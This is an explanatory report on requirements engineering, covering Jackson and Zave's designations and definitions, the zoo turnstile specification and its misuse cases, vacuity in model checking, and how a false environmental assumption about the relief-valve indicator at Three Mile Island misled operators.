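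Jackson's second example shows why a writer may prefer a definition even where a designation might have worked. An office telephone system has three ground terms: Ringing(p, t), for a telephone p that is ringing at time t; OffHook(e, p, t), for an event in which p goes off the hook; and SpeakerOn(e, p, t), for an event in which somebody presses its speaker button. Then

Answer(e, p, t) ≝ Ringing(p, t) ∧ (OffHook(e, p, t) ∨ SpeakerOn(e, p, t))

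Lifting the handset to make a call is an OffHook event but not an Answer, while pressing the speaker button on a ringing phone is an Answer but need not be an OffHook event. Jackson concludes that there is no reason to force classes of phenomena into a hierarchy, since different purposes call for different groupings of the same events. Designating Answer, for example as "in event e somebody answers p", would have given observers another rule to interpret. Because Answer is defined instead, observers can decide every case in which they can apply the three ground terms.

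A definition may settle some cases in a way the customer dislikes. Many office systems let an employee take a colleague's call from their own desk by keying in a code. Under Jackson's formula, nobody has answered the ringing phone, though the caller is already talking to someone. If the customer requires that somebody answer every call within 20 seconds, the system will report a failure. The developers can fix this by designating the pick-up event and adding it to the formula, without arguing about what "answer" really means.

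### "That's what I mean by student"

Zave and Jackson's "Four Dark Corners" includes a short dialogue in which a speaker turns an assertion into a definition halfway through. Leite (2023), in *A Never-Ending Story*, reprints it in a review of common misunderstandings about requirements. Able, who is formalising a university, takes student and course as basic types and enrolled as a relation, and writes:

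∀s ∀c (enrolled(s, c) ⇒ student(s) ∧ course(c))

Baker doubts that only students enrol in courses. Able replies, "But that's what I mean by student!"

Suppose Baker was thinking of a lecturer who takes an evening class in Spanish. The lecturer looked like a counterexample until Able replied. Now the lecturer counts as a student because they enrolled, and so does anyone else Baker might find on a class list. Able has ruled out counterexamples to the formula, but Baker can no longer learn anything from it about who enrols at the university.

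The reply is not even a complete definition. The formula counts everyone who enrols as a student, but it leaves open whether an undergraduate on a year's leave, who is taking no courses, is one. To complete the definition, Able would have to write something like student(s) ≝ ∃c enrolled(s, c), which would exclude the undergraduate. Other parts of the specification presumably use "student" in its ordinary sense. If one rule reserves library cards for students and another forbids students to mark exams, then under Able's definition the undergraduate would lose a card and the lecturer could no longer mark.

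Able could have answered Baker properly in several ways. Able could have designated student, say as "the registrar's list of degree candidates includes s", and accepted that the lecturer refutes the formula. Able could also have kept the definition but chosen a word with fewer associations, such as "enrollee". Or Able might have meant the formula in the optative mood, as a requirement that the new enrolment system turn away everyone who is not a student. Then the lecturer doesn't show that Able was wrong, though the university may want to reconsider the requirement. The symbols are identical in each case, so Able has to state which case applies.

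Leite takes the dialogue to show that formalisation brings its promised benefits only if an ontology, an organised account of a field's terms, grounds the terms it uses. He adds that several proposals based on formal descriptions do not settle how to ground their terms. Typed languages can make the problem harder to see. If Able declares enrolled as a relation between members of the type Student and members of the type Course, the claim that only students enrol in courses becomes part of the declaration, and Baker cannot write down the lecturer's enrolment as a counterexample.

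### Readers who adjust the meaning

Baker could at least question Able, but people who read a document without designations have to guess. Jackson thinks they end up treating the assertions as if they were designations. They start from the ordinary sense of a word and test it against each sentence, becoming more confident of it if it fits and changing it if it doesn't. They have to do this for every undesignated term more or less at once. So when an assertion seems false, they revise their reading, and they challenge the assertion only when they find a formal contradiction or when the reading it needs is no longer credible.

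Suppose the warehouse specification had no designations and contained the sentence "Stock equals receipts less issues." An accountant who knows that warehouses lose goods would probably not object, because she would assume that "stock" means the figure in the books. Twenty pages later, the specification requires the system to accept an order whenever there is enough stock to fill it. A storekeeper would take "stock" there to mean the widgets on the shelf. Both would approve the document, and the system would accept an order for 50 widgets when only 47 were on the shelf. A proof would not have caught this, because its steps are valid under either reading.

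Jackson cites no study of how people read specifications, but the account is plausible, partly because the habit works well in conversation, where listeners do better to look for a sensible meaning than to object to every odd sentence. He also connects it with "ontological drift", Robinson and Bannon's (1991) term for what happens when an abstraction passes between groups in an organisation and each group interprets it according to its own meanings.

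In pure mathematics, assertions can legitimately fix the meaning of terms. David Hilbert's axioms for geometry (1899) are the only account he gives of "point" and "line", so any objects that satisfy them can serve as points and lines. The logician Gottlob Frege objected in letters to Hilbert that axioms should be truths, and that a sentence cannot express a truth about points while it is still giving the word "point" its meaning. Most mathematicians sided with Hilbert because they need no particular points, but a warehouse manager is concerned with particular widgets. Jackson therefore insists that requirements engineering is not a branch of pure mathematics or logic, and that its practitioners may not wait until a description is complete to interpret its terms.

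### What notations mark

According to Zave, the framework in "Four Dark Corners" sets minimum standards for the information that a requirements language should represent. Jackson asks in particular that a notation distinguish designated terms from defined ones, and definitions from assertions. He finds this lacking in Z, a specification language based on set theory in which writers group declarations and conditions into boxes called schemas. In a common style of writing Z, one schema might describe a library and another a school:

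- Books Lent declares a set of books, lent, and a function lent_to from books to people, with the condition lent = dom lent_to.
- Desks Assigned declares a set of children, enrolled, and a function assigned from desks to children, with the condition enrolled = rng assigned.

Here "dom" is the set of books for which the function gives a borrower, and "rng" is the set of children to whom it assigns a desk. Jackson takes the library condition as a definition, so that a book being lent means that it has been lent to somebody. He takes the school condition as an assertion that every enrolled child has a desk. A head teacher could refute this by finding an enrolled child without one. The equation is stronger than Jackson's assertion, since it also rules out a desk for a child who is not enrolled.

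The notation does not distinguish a definition from an assertion. Jackson writes only that "we may reasonably suppose" the library condition to be a definition, and this supposition rests on what everyone knows about libraries. Someone reading about an unfamiliar industry would not have that background. A librarian might instead designate lent as "the book is off the premises with the library's permission". The same condition would then be an assertion, and a book lent without a record of the borrower would refute it.

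Some languages, such as TLA+, Leslie Lamport's language for specifying concurrent systems, mark part of the difference. In TLA+, writers define terms with a double equals sign and declare terms that have no definition as constants or variables. The library condition would be lent == DOMAIN lent_to. For the school, the writer would declare enrolled as a variable and relate it to the desks with a single equals sign, so a reader can see that the equation could be false. But TLA+ has no construct for a recognition rule, which has to go in a comment, and no keyword that separates what the environment does from what the machine must do.

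The proof assistant Lean has the keywords "def" for definitions and "axiom" for statements that the user accepts without proof. If Able defined student with "def", Lean could prove that everyone who enrols is a student without any claim about the university. If Able wrote the same sentence as an axiom, Lean's command for printing a theorem's axioms would list it under every theorem that relied on it. A writer can also use "axiom" to introduce a ground term such as enrolled, so the list can mix ground terms with claims about them. Baker could go through the list and ask for a recognition rule for each term and a possible counterexample for each claim. Lean can't provide either, because in Lean too a recognition rule is only a comment.

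## A worked example: the zoo turnstile

Zave describes the examples in "Four Dark Corners" as small and fragmentary, and refers readers to the turnstile paper she and Jackson wrote in 1995 for a complete one. In it, a zoo has already bought a turnstile for its entrance, and developers must write the software to control it. The turnstile has a rotating barrier, a coin slot and an electrical connection to a small computer, which is the machine. The environment is the turnstile mechanism and its use by visitors. To get in, a visitor pushes the barrier to an intermediate position, which is impossible when the turnstile is locked. From there the barrier keeps turning by itself until it is back where it started, gently pushing the visitor into the zoo.

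### Five designations

Jackson and Zave first decide which phenomena matter and write a designation for each. Every recognition rule begins "In event e".

| Term | Recognition rule: in event e ... | Shared with the machine? | Controlled by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push(e) | a visitor pushes the barrier to its intermediate position | Yes | Environment |
| Enter(e) | a visitor pushes the barrier fully home and so gains entry to the zoo | No | Environment |
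| Coin(e) | a valid coin is inserted into the coin slot | Yes | Environment |
| Lock(e) | the turnstile receives a locking signal | Yes | Machine |
| Unlock(e) | the turnstile receives an unlocking signal | Yes | Machine |

Enter and Coin are designated because the customer cares about entries and payments, and the requirement could not be stated without Enter. Lock and Unlock are the only listed events that the machine can cause. Push is needed to explain how a locking signal affects who gets in, because it is the last point at which a lock can still keep a visitor out. Jackson and Zave also designate five general terms for time, such as Earlier(e, f), and treat events as instantaneous and strictly ordered.

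The list also defines the subject of the problem. Jackson and Zave observe that without designations, people can easily drift between subjects. The requirement might concern the turnstile, the admission of visitors in general, the zoo's profits or the profits of the company that owns the zoo. If it concerned profits, the developers might reasonably recommend free entry, or selling the zoo and redeveloping the land. The five terms exclude such proposals because nobody can use them to write a sentence about profit or land.

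Jackson and Zave had to investigate the mechanism and its wiring to find out which events are shared. The turnstile signals a Push and a Coin to the machine, but not an Enter. The signal must also show whether the event is a Push or a Coin. If the turnstile sent the same signal for both, the machine would take part in both events but could not tell them apart. Jackson and Zave also decided to ignore the delay in the wires. If the delay mattered, they would treat the wiring as part of the environment and distinguish an event at the turnstile's end from the event at the machine's end.

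Control here means the power to start an event spontaneously. If no visitors come, there will be no Push and no Coin, whatever the machine does. The machine can prevent a Push by locking the turnstile, but it can neither prevent nor cause a Coin.

The rule for Enter does not quite match the mechanism. In the rule, the visitor pushes the barrier all the way back to its initial position, but in the description the barrier does the second half of the turn by itself. Read literally, the rule would never produce an Enter event, so a turnstile that never locked would satisfy any limit on entries. Most readers will mentally correct the rule, but a better version would be "the barrier returns to its initial position and a visitor so gains entry to the zoo".

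### What the environment guarantees

Jackson and Zave label indicative descriptions IND and optative ones OPT. The first assertion about the environment, IND1, is that Push and Enter events alternate, starting with a Push. A visitor cannot enter without pushing, and the next visitor cannot push until the previous one has entered. Two pushes in a row would refute IND1. IND1 does not imply that anyone ever pushes, or that a push leads to an entry.

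IND2 concerns the lock, and here they first need a definition. They define three states by the order of the signals so far. The turnstile is in state LU0 at the start, and again after each Lock that follows an Unlock. It is in LU1 after an Unlock, and it moves to LU2 for good if two signals of the same kind arrive in a row, or if the first signal of all is a Lock. The assertion then uses this definition:

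∀e, v ((LU0(v) ∧ Ends(e, v)) ⇒ ¬Push(e))

Here v is an interval between two successive events and e is the event that ends it. The formula means that nobody can push the barrier while the turnstile is in LU0. A visitor who pushed it before the first Unlock would refute this, so the assertion also requires the turnstile to be locked when the machine starts.

Jackson and Zave assert nothing about LU2 because they do not know what the mechanism does there. It might ignore the extra signal, break, or stay locked or unlocked permanently. If somebody later finds out, they can add an assertion without changing the others.

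IND4 gives two delays, both caused by hydraulic damping. At least 750 milliseconds pass between a Push and the following Enter, and at least 10 milliseconds between an Enter and the next Push.

### From requirement to specification

The customer wants two things: nobody should enter without paying, and anybody who has paid should be able to enter. The first becomes OPT1:

∀v, m, n ((Enter#(v, m) ∧ Coin#(v, n)) ⇒ m ≤ n)

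Enter#(v, m) means that m Enter events occurred before interval v, and Coin# and Push# count the other events in the same way. OPT1 requires that entries never exceed payments. Jackson and Zave do not require payments and entries to alternate, because a teacher with a school group will want to put in all the coins first. But the counts don't record who paid. If a teacher puts in 30 coins and a stranger slips into the queue, the stranger gets in and the last child does not, yet OPT1 is still true.

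Under OPT2, whose conclusion is written partly in English, the machine will not prevent another Enter event when entries are fewer than payments. Jackson and Zave chose this wording because no machine could guarantee that everyone who pays gets in. A police cordon may block the way, or the visitor may be unwilling to push.

Neither requirement is a specification yet, because both mention Enter, which the machine does not share. The machine could satisfy OPT1 only by forcing people to pay or by stopping them from entering, and it controls neither payment nor entry. OPT1 also constrains the counts after an event, but the machine has to act before the event.

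Jackson and Zave remove Enter first. From IND1 it follows that the number of entries is always equal to the number of pushes or one less. Therefore, if pushes never exceed payments, entries don't either. That condition is OPT1a:

∀v, m, n ((Push#(v, m) ∧ Coin#(v, n)) ⇒ m ≤ n)

OPT1a is stricter than what the customer asked for. A visitor who pushed first and dropped in a coin while the barrier was turning would satisfy OPT1 but violate OPT1a. Jackson and Zave call the strengthening inevitable, because after a push the machine can neither stop the entry nor make the visitor pay.

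To keep pushes from exceeding payments, the machine has to lock the turnstile when the two counts are equal. To satisfy OPT2, it has to unlock when there is a coin in credit. This gives five conditions, which together are the specification:

- OPT3: Unlock and Lock signals alternate, starting with Unlock.
- OPT4: if the turnstile is locked and pushes equal coins, the machine does not unlock it.
- OPT5: if the turnstile is unlocked and pushes are fewer than coins, the machine does not lock it.
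- OPT6: the turnstile never stays locked for 250 milliseconds or more while pushes are fewer than coins.
- OPT7: the turnstile never stays unlocked for 760 milliseconds or more while pushes equal coins.

The figure in OPT7 is the sum of the delays in IND4. After a push that uses up the last coin, the next push cannot come until the barrier has reached its home position (750 milliseconds) and another visitor has reached the intermediate position (10 more). The figure in OPT6 is how long a paying visitor may have to wait for the lock to open. The visitor will wait longer if someone else is still in the barrier, but the machine does not cause that extra delay.

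Suppose Ann pays at time 0. The machine must unlock before 250 milliseconds have passed. She pushes at 1,000 milliseconds, so the number of pushes now equals the number of coins, and the machine must lock before 1,760 unless somebody else pays. If Ben drops in a coin at 1,600, OPT5 forbids the machine to lock. Ben can push as soon as the barrier is free, which may be as early as 1,760. A machine that had locked immediately after Ann's push would have to unlock for Ben, and OPT6 would give it until 1,850 to do so, so he might find the barrier locked for up to 90 milliseconds. Jackson and Zave prefer the machine that waits before locking. They point out that this machine is awkward to describe under a common assumption in specifying such systems, that the machine reacts to each event before the next one happens.

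The claim to prove is therefore

IND1, IND2, IND4, OPT3, OPT4, OPT5, OPT6, OPT7 ⊢ OPT1 ∧ OPT2

Suppose some push makes pushes outnumber coins, and consider the first one. Just before it, the two counts were equal. If the turnstile was locked, IND2 rules the push out. If it was unlocked, it had been unlocked with equal counts since the previous push, because under OPT4 the machine does not unlock when the counts are equal. By IND1 and IND4, the next push could come no sooner than 760 milliseconds after that one, and by then, under OPT7, either the machine had locked the turnstile or somebody had paid. So no such push can occur, which proves OPT1a, and OPT1 follows from it.

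The argument for OPT2 is weaker. Jackson and Zave admit that their steps are too informal to count as a proof and that they ignored some subtleties about Push and Enter. One is that none of the three environment assertions (IND1, IND2 and IND4) guarantees that a visitor who pushes will get in. In the opening description of the turnstile, the barrier keeps turning by itself, so the visitor does get in, but no assertion states this. A barrier that jammed halfway whenever the machine sent a Lock signal would satisfy all three assertions and still trap visitors who had paid.

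### Two machine-readable versions

Siegel (2024), in *Model of Jackson-Zave Turnstile Example*, rewrote the turnstile in Alloy, a specification language whose tool searches for counterexamples among all cases up to a chosen size. He had to supply several things that the 1995 paper does not spell out, including a fixed set of coins, a fixed set of people who can each push only once, and an initial state in which the turnstile is locked and nobody has paid, pushed or entered. Alloy has no clock, so he added a variable that records which of the two delays must have passed since a Lock became due. He replaced the English half of OPT2 with a formula stating that whenever fewer people have entered than coins have gone in, the turnstile will eventually be unlocked, or somebody will have pushed and not yet entered.

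Siegel weakened two of the conditions on the machine. Instead of the 760-millisecond limit, he required only that the record never contain both delays, and instead of the 250-millisecond limit, only that the machine unlock eventually. Weaker premises make the result stronger, because a requirement that follows from them also follows from the original ones. But neither his premises nor his version of OPT2 includes the 250-millisecond limit, so his check gives no information about how long a paying visitor waits.

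Siegel checked OPT1 and OPT2 with two people and two coins over 20 steps, then with up to three and up to four of each over 30 steps. The tool found no counterexample. The largest check of OPT1 took just over two minutes on a laptop-class processor. Each person accounts for at most one coin, unlock, push, entry and lock, so four people can cause at most 20 events, and 30 steps cover everything that can happen at that size. The checks do not cover five people, but a fifth visitor probably could not do anything that four could not. He also had the tool produce a run like Ann and Ben's, in which a second visitor pays and enters with no Lock in between.

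His first version passed the same checks even though it computed time incorrectly, an error he corrected a few days later. The error evidently did not matter for these requirements, and the checks did not reveal it.

In *Unifying Requirements and Code* (2016), Naumchev, Meyer and Rivera write the turnstile in Eiffel, a programming language that lets programmers attach logical conditions to code. Each designation becomes an operation with a history of when it happened, and the nouns in the recognition rules suggest where it belongs: push goes with the barrier, coin with the coin slot and enter with the zoo. To express that Enter is not shared, they give the zoo a reference to its turnstile but give the turnstile none to the zoo, so the turnstile's code cannot refer to entries. OPT1 becomes a condition that must hold in every state of the zoo. They also express OPT2 formally, which they thought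 impossible in predicate or temporal logic, although Siegel later wrote a version of it in Alloy's temporal logic.

The Eiffel version shows that a programmer can carry designated terms into the same language as the program, but it does not establish the entailment. Naumchev and colleagues left to future work a proof that their conditions are consistent, and their verification tool could not yet handle the kind of condition they used for OPT2. One translation also blurs the distinction between Jackson and Zave's moods. The assertion that nobody can push a locked barrier becomes a precondition of push. In Eiffel, a precondition is an obligation on whoever calls the operation, so the translation turns a physical fact about the lock into an obligation on the visitor.

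### A climber, a carried child and a false coin

Jackson and Zave do not test their designations against visitors who misuse the turnstile, and neither do Siegel or Naumchev and colleagues. The new analysis below applies the five recognition rules, as written, to three such visitors and compares three ways to repair the description: adding a designation, adding an environment assertion, or openly weakening its claims.

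| | Climber | Carried child | False coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | A visitor climbs over the barrier | A parent pays once and carries a child through | The slot accepts a worthless disc and a visitor walks in |
| Events under the five rules | None | One Coin, one Push, one Enter | One Push, one Enter, no Coin |
| Is OPT1 true? | Yes | Yes | No |
| New designation | Admit(e, p) | Admit(e, p) | Accept(e) |
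| New assertion | People get in only by Enter events | Each Enter event lets in one person | The slot accepts all valid coins and nothing else |
| Narrower claim | Completed turns of the barrier never exceed payments | The zoo gets one coin per turn, not one per person | Entries never exceed accepted objects |

If ten visitors pay and walk in and an eleventh climbs over, there have been ten Coin events and ten Enter events. OPT1 and every environment assertion are true, and the machine has met its specification. Yet the customer asked that nobody enter without paying. This failure could not show up in Siegel's model, because a person in it can enter only after pushing.

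It may seem enough to assert that the turnstile is the only way in. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, do so for a similar turnstile at a city park. Among the properties of the environment that they list are a fence too tall for anyone to jump over and too deep for anyone to burrow under. But nobody can write this assertion with the five terms, since they include no word for getting into the zoo by another route. It needs a designation such as

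Admit(e, p) ≅ in event e visitor p passes from outside the zoo to inside

The assertion is then ∀e, p (Admit(e, p) ⇒ Enter(e)). The warehouse needed a separate term for its actual stock for the same reason. The requirement should also change to limit admissions rather than Enter events. If the developers add Admit and change the requirement but forget the assertion, the proof fails, so they at least learn that something is missing.

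The assertion may well be false. New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority reports that subway riders evade fares by jumping over turnstiles, ducking under them and passing through in pairs, but that most evaders walk through an open emergency gate. It estimated that subway fare evasion cost it $285 million in 2022. According to METRO Magazine, some riders also pull the barrier back just far enough to squeeze past, which is not an Enter event either. A zoo will probably also have a gate for wheelchairs and pushchairs that people can walk through.

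The zoo can change the environment to bring the assertion closer to true. The MTA found that jumping fell by more than 20% at four stations where it fitted fins to the turnstiles, and that pulling the barrier back fell by 80% on turnstiles it had modified. METRO Magazine later reported a 60% fall in jumping at stations with fins and sleeves. These reductions are useful, but the assertion that nobody gets in another way is still false if one person does. Godfrey and colleagues advise developers to consider how likely each assumption is to fail and how serious the failure would be, then decide whether the system should guard against it.

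The narrower claim is probably the best choice unless the zoo has a high fence and staff at every gate. The developers were asked only to write software for a turnstile that somebody else chose. They can promise that completed turns never exceed payments, and tell the customer that this does not cover climbers. The customer can then decide whether to hire an attendant.

**The carried child.** A parent with a toddler in their arms puts in one coin and turns the barrier once. Two people are now inside, but there has been one Enter event, because the rule describes a turn of the barrier and not a number of people. The assertion that rescued the proof from the climber doesn't help, since the child did come in through the turnstile. The developers would need another one, that no Enter event admits two people:

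∀e, p, q ((Admit(e, p) ∧ Admit(e, q)) ⇒ p = q)

With both assertions, admissions cannot exceed Enter events, and the original proof supplies the remaining steps. But a parent and toddler going through together will refute the second assertion, and a barrier narrow enough to prevent this would keep out many adults. It is more useful to ask whether the customer minds. Many zoos let small children in free, and a director who said that "no-one" should enter without paying may not have been thinking of them. If so, the requirement was wrong, and the turnstile did what the director wanted.

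A park version of the problem, taught at the University of Waterloo, has the same gap. In *Software Requirements Specification & Analysis*, slides by Atlee, Berry and colleagues (2020), the requirement is to collect $1 from each visitor, and the specification is to collect $1 for every rotation of the turnstile. These agree only if each rotation lets in one visitor.

Claiming only one coin per turn works well for the child but less well for two adults who squeeze through together, although the formal record of both cases is one Coin, one Push and one Enter. The customer who accepts the toddler will object to the second adult. To distinguish the cases, the requirement would have to cover only visitors above a certain age, and the designation of a visitor would have to include a way of telling their age. The machine cannot judge age, so the zoo would again have to employ an attendant or admit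 that the turnstile counts turns rather than visitors.

Suppose a visitor puts in a worthless disc, the slot signals a coin, and the machine unlocks. This is not a Coin event, because the rule requires a valid coin. After the visitor walks in, there has been one entry and no payment, so OPT1 is false. The machine has also violated OPT4, since it unlocked the turnstile when there had been no pushes and no coins. The programmer could not have avoided this if the slot sends the same signal for a disc as for a coin, because the machine has no information about whether a coin is valid. In that case, by Jackson and Zave's test, Coin is not a shared phenomenon and does not belong in a specification.

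"Valid" could also mean whatever the slot accepts, and then OPT1 stays true even though the zoo has collected discs instead of money. The word doesn't settle which reading is right.

The clean repair is to split the term. Coin keeps its rule and becomes a phenomenon of the environment alone. A new term takes its place in the specification:

Accept(e) ≅ in event e the coin slot sends its coin signal to the machine

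OPT1 now depends on every accepted object being a valid coin. OPT2 depends on the slot accepting every valid coin, since otherwise a visitor with a worn but genuine coin will pay and find the barrier locked. These conditions are hard to satisfy together, because a slot with a stricter test will reject more discs and probably more worn coins too. The rule for Coin has another flaw. If the slot rejects a genuine coin and returns it, a valid coin was still "inserted", although the visitor has not paid. It would be better to write that the slot keeps the coin.

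An assertion about a coin slot can also stop being true without any change at the zoo. In the early 1980s, Connecticut introduced a 17½¢ token for its motorway tolls that was almost exactly the size and shape of New York's 75¢ subway token. Time's *Slugging the subways* reports that the same firm made both and that officials from the two sides had not consulted each other. The subway was already losing up to $1 million a year to foreign coins and other objects in its turnstiles. New York later put a little iron in its tokens, and Friia, who writes about the city's history, describes turnstiles that measured the iron and dropped counterfeits into the return slot. An accepted object was then more likely to be a genuine token.

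For the false coin, splitting the term and asserting that the slot is accurate seems better than claiming only that entries never exceed accepted objects, because the zoo can easily check the assertion. When staff empty the box in the evening, they can count the valid coins and compare the total with the number of signals the machine recorded. The weaker claim would be true even on a day when the box held only discs.

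## How a valid proof can misdescribe the world

Someone can climb into the zoo without paying even if every step of the turnstile proof is correct. If a proof is valid, its conclusion is true under every interpretation of its terms that makes its premises true. Applying the terms to the world as the customer intended is only one interpretation a reader might have in mind, and the proof does not identify it.

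A small example needs only three people, a, b and c, who work at a laboratory where the customer wants everyone admitted to be cleared:

∀x (Admitted(x) ⇒ Cleared(x))

A security officer has checked a and c. A clerk filed c's result under b's name, so the records list a and b as cleared. The guard copies the door list from the records and admits a and b. The developers prove that the door opens only for cleared people. Their premises are that the door opens only for people on the list and that everyone on the list is cleared. The table shows what happens when "cleared" refers to the records and when it refers to the officer's checks.

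| | Cleared = the records clear the person | Cleared = the officer has checked the person |
|---|---|---|
| Who is admitted | a, b | a, b |
| Who is on the list | a, b | a, b |
| Who is cleared | a, b | a, c |
| Everyone admitted is on the list | True | True |
| Everyone on the list is cleared | True | False |
| Everyone admitted is cleared | True | False |

Suppose an auditor confirms the second premise by comparing the list with the records, and the director takes the conclusion to be about checks. The auditor made the comparison correctly, and the director can follow every step of the proof. Yet b is inside without a check. The auditor and the director changed interpretations between the premises and the conclusion, and no proof checker could detect the change, because the formulas are the same under both interpretations.

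The proof is still somewhat useful to the director. The conclusion is false under the director's reading, so at least one premise must be false too. Once somebody discovers that nobody checked b, the director knows that only two claims need re-examining.

### Why more formulas do not fix the meaning

Developers can add formulas until only one interpretation is left, but it may be the wrong one, because formulas rule out only the interpretations that make them false. With three people there are eight possible sets of cleared people. If a and b are on the list, the second premise rules out six of these and leaves {a, b} and {a, b, c}. A further formula stating that c is not cleared leaves only {a, b}, which is the clerk's mistaken version.

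The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) that even a complete list of true sentences would not settle what the words refer to. His permutation argument can be applied to the laboratory. We take the officer's checks as giving the correct reading, and then change what the terms refer to, so that whatever applied to a now applies to b, whatever applied to b applies to c, and whatever applied to c applies to a. "Admitted" now applies to b and c, "cleared" applies to a and b, and the name "Ben", which referred to b, refers to c. "Everyone admitted is cleared" was false because of b and is now false because of c. "Ben is not cleared" is still true. Every other sentence in these terms also keeps its truth value, although "cleared" now applies to someone whom nobody checked. In Putnam's own example, "cat" comes to refer to cherries and "mat" to trees, and "A cat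 is on a mat" is still true.

The mathematician Max Newman made a related point in 1928 against Bertrand Russell, who held that people can know only the structure of the physical world and not the nature of the things in it. Newman replied that any collection with enough things in it can be arranged to have any given structure. A claim about structure alone therefore conveys only how many things there are, and Russell conceded the point in a letter.

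If "admitted" has a recognition rule and "cleared" has none, the laboratory's rule that everyone admitted is cleared means only that some set of people includes everyone admitted. This is trivially true, because the set of all three people does. If the developers add that at most one person is cleared, the two formulas together imply that at most one person is admitted, which is a claim about the world. Formulas containing an undesignated term describe the world only through what they imply about the terms that have designations.

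In practice a designation is enough to choose between the readings:

Cleared(x) ≅ the security officer has interviewed x and verified x's identity papers

An auditor who follows this rule asks the officer instead of looking in the filing cabinet, and so learns about b. Nobody will follow Putnam's rotated reading, under which a person is cleared if the officer checked the person before them in the sequence a, b, c. But people do confuse records with checks, and a recognition rule excludes that confusion.

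A philosopher can still object that the rule is written in English, and that Putnam's argument applies to "officer" and "interviewed" as much as to "cleared". Putnam anticipated the reply that causes fix what words refer to, and said that this was just more theory, which anybody could reinterpret. The philosopher David Lewis answered that some groupings of things are more natural than others and so are better candidates for what a word means. A designation relies on words that its users already apply in the same way, and leaves philosophers to explain how they do so. That is reasonable for a laboratory door, but a designation does not answer someone who doubts that words refer to anything definite.

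### Four kinds of failure

Real projects fail in more ordinary ways than Putnam's. Most of the failures in this report are of four kinds, and each kind leaves different evidence.

| What is wrong | At the laboratory | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| A term is tied to a sign of the phenomenon | "Cleared" applies to anyone whom the records clear | Somebody looks at the phenomenon directly and finds that the sign is wrong |
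| A relevant phenomenon has no term | People also come in through the loading bay | The customer objects to an event although every formula is true |
| Two groups read a term differently | The personnel office counts a check made at hiring, and the guards count only checks made this year | Each group's own tests succeed, and trouble starts when one group relies on the other's results |
| Nothing satisfies a rule's condition | An alarm must sound when someone with a revoked clearance enters, but the clerks never record a revocation | The rule never fails, even with the alarm unplugged |

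A sign can be right for years before it goes wrong, so a long record of success is weak evidence that a term refers to the right thing. If the clerk misfiles one result in a thousand, the first few hundred admissions will probably look perfect. A trained classifier that decides who is cleared would be another sign with its own errors.

A missing term is the hardest problem to find from the documents, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. For example, the zoo's five terms gave nobody a reason to think about the climber. Different readings of a term are easier to find if the two groups discuss a few awkward cases together, although one group may change the term's meaning to keep a sentence true, as Able did when responding to Baker.

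### Rules that are true because they never apply

In ordinary logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. So a rule about revoked clearances is true of a laboratory where nobody's clearance is ever revoked, whatever the alarm does. Computer scientists call this vacuity. Beatty and Bryant, who noted the problem in hardware verification in the 1990s, called it antecedent failure because the rule's "if" part, its antecedent, is never true.

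Vacuity matters most in model checking, in which a program examines every possible behaviour of a formal model and reports whether each formula is true of it. If a formula is false, the engineer gets a counterexample. If it is true, the engineer usually gets only a confirmation, which is the same for a vacuous formula as for a useful one. Ilan Beer and three colleagues at IBM in Haifa built a check that replaces part of a formula with something that should make the whole formula false. In the laboratory's rule, "the alarm sounds" could become "false". If the model checker still finds the formula true, that part had no influence on the result. For formulas that are not vacuous, the tool also produces a witness, which is a run of the model in which the condition occurs and the rule applies.

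Beer and colleagues reported that, in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, typically about 20% of the formulas were trivially true, and that these cases always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment. An engineer who saw only confirmations in those runs would have been misled by about one in five of them. The figure reflects the team's experience with early runs at one company rather than a controlled count, so it should not be applied to finished specifications or to other fields.

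Later work qualifies the word "always". Ben-David and Kupferman report in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* that users find some vacuity results highly informative and others meaningless. In *Vacuity in practice*, Ben-David, Copty and colleagues cite studies in which engineers did not regard every vacuity as a problem, and warn that a user may wait a long time for results of no interest. Shoham Ben-David was also one of Beer's co-authors, so the revision comes partly from the same group.

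A vacuous result can be harmless. Suppose the laboratory has one rule that no uncleared person is ever admitted, and another that an alarm sounds within ten seconds if an uncleared person is admitted. The second rule is vacuously true in any model that satisfies the first, but the customer still wants it in case the door fails. When a result is vacuous, the engineer should therefore find out why the condition never occurs.

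Designations can make a rule vacuous in a way that no model checker can detect. Suppose the recognition rule for Revoked(x) is "form R7 is on file for x", and the laboratory stopped using form R7 last year. In the formal model, Revoked can be true or false of anyone, so the tool finds runs in which the alarm rule applies and reports nothing unusual, even though the condition never occurs in the laboratory. To find this out, someone must count how often the term has applied to real people and be suspicious if the count is zero.

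### The relief valve at Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began on 28 March 1979, when feedwater stopped flowing at the plant's second reactor. The coolant heated and expanded, and a relief valve opened, as designed, at the top of the pressurizer, the tank that regulates the coolant's pressure. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open. The President's Commission on the accident found that the light in the control room showed only that the signal to close had been sent. According to the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, the staff therefore did not know that cooling water was pouring out of the valve as steam.

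The wiring made the light follow the current in the valve's electromagnet:

IndicateValveShut(v, t) ⇔ ¬Current(v, t)

The operators needed the light to agree with the valve, which is Jackson's formula for the requirement. It follows from the wiring together with one assertion about the environment:

¬Current(v, t) ⇔ ValveShut(v, t)

The deduction was still valid on the morning of the accident, but the assertion was false because the current was off and the valve was open.

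The history of the light both supports and weakens Jackson's claim that a missing designation made the mistake easy. The valve had stuck open at the same reactor about a year earlier, and the plant fitted the light in response. The engineers therefore knew that the valve could fail to shut, and it is hard to argue that they lacked the concept. Perhaps a position sensor was expensive or awkward to fit, in which case a better vocabulary would not have changed the decision.

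But that history had refuted the assertion before anyone relied on it. If somebody had written the assertion beside the wiring diagram, a reviewer could have found a counterexample in the plant's own records, which included a stuck valve. The reviewer could also have seen that the light would be wrong in exactly the situation that had led the plant to install it, because a stuck-open valve has no current in its electromagnet and the light would show it as shut.

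The operators also had a recognition rule. The label beside the light read "Light on – RC-RV2 open", RC-RV2 being the plant's name for the valve, so they reasonably took an unlit light to mean a shut valve. Strictly, the control room had a designation, but it tied the light to the wrong phenomenon. A label describing the light as an indicator of power to the electromagnet would have been accurate, and it might have prompted an operator to look for other evidence about the valve. The pipe leading away from the valve was hot, but the operators attributed this to a leak they already knew about. They adjusted their reading of the temperature to fit the light, much as Jackson's readers adjust the meaning of a word to fit a text.

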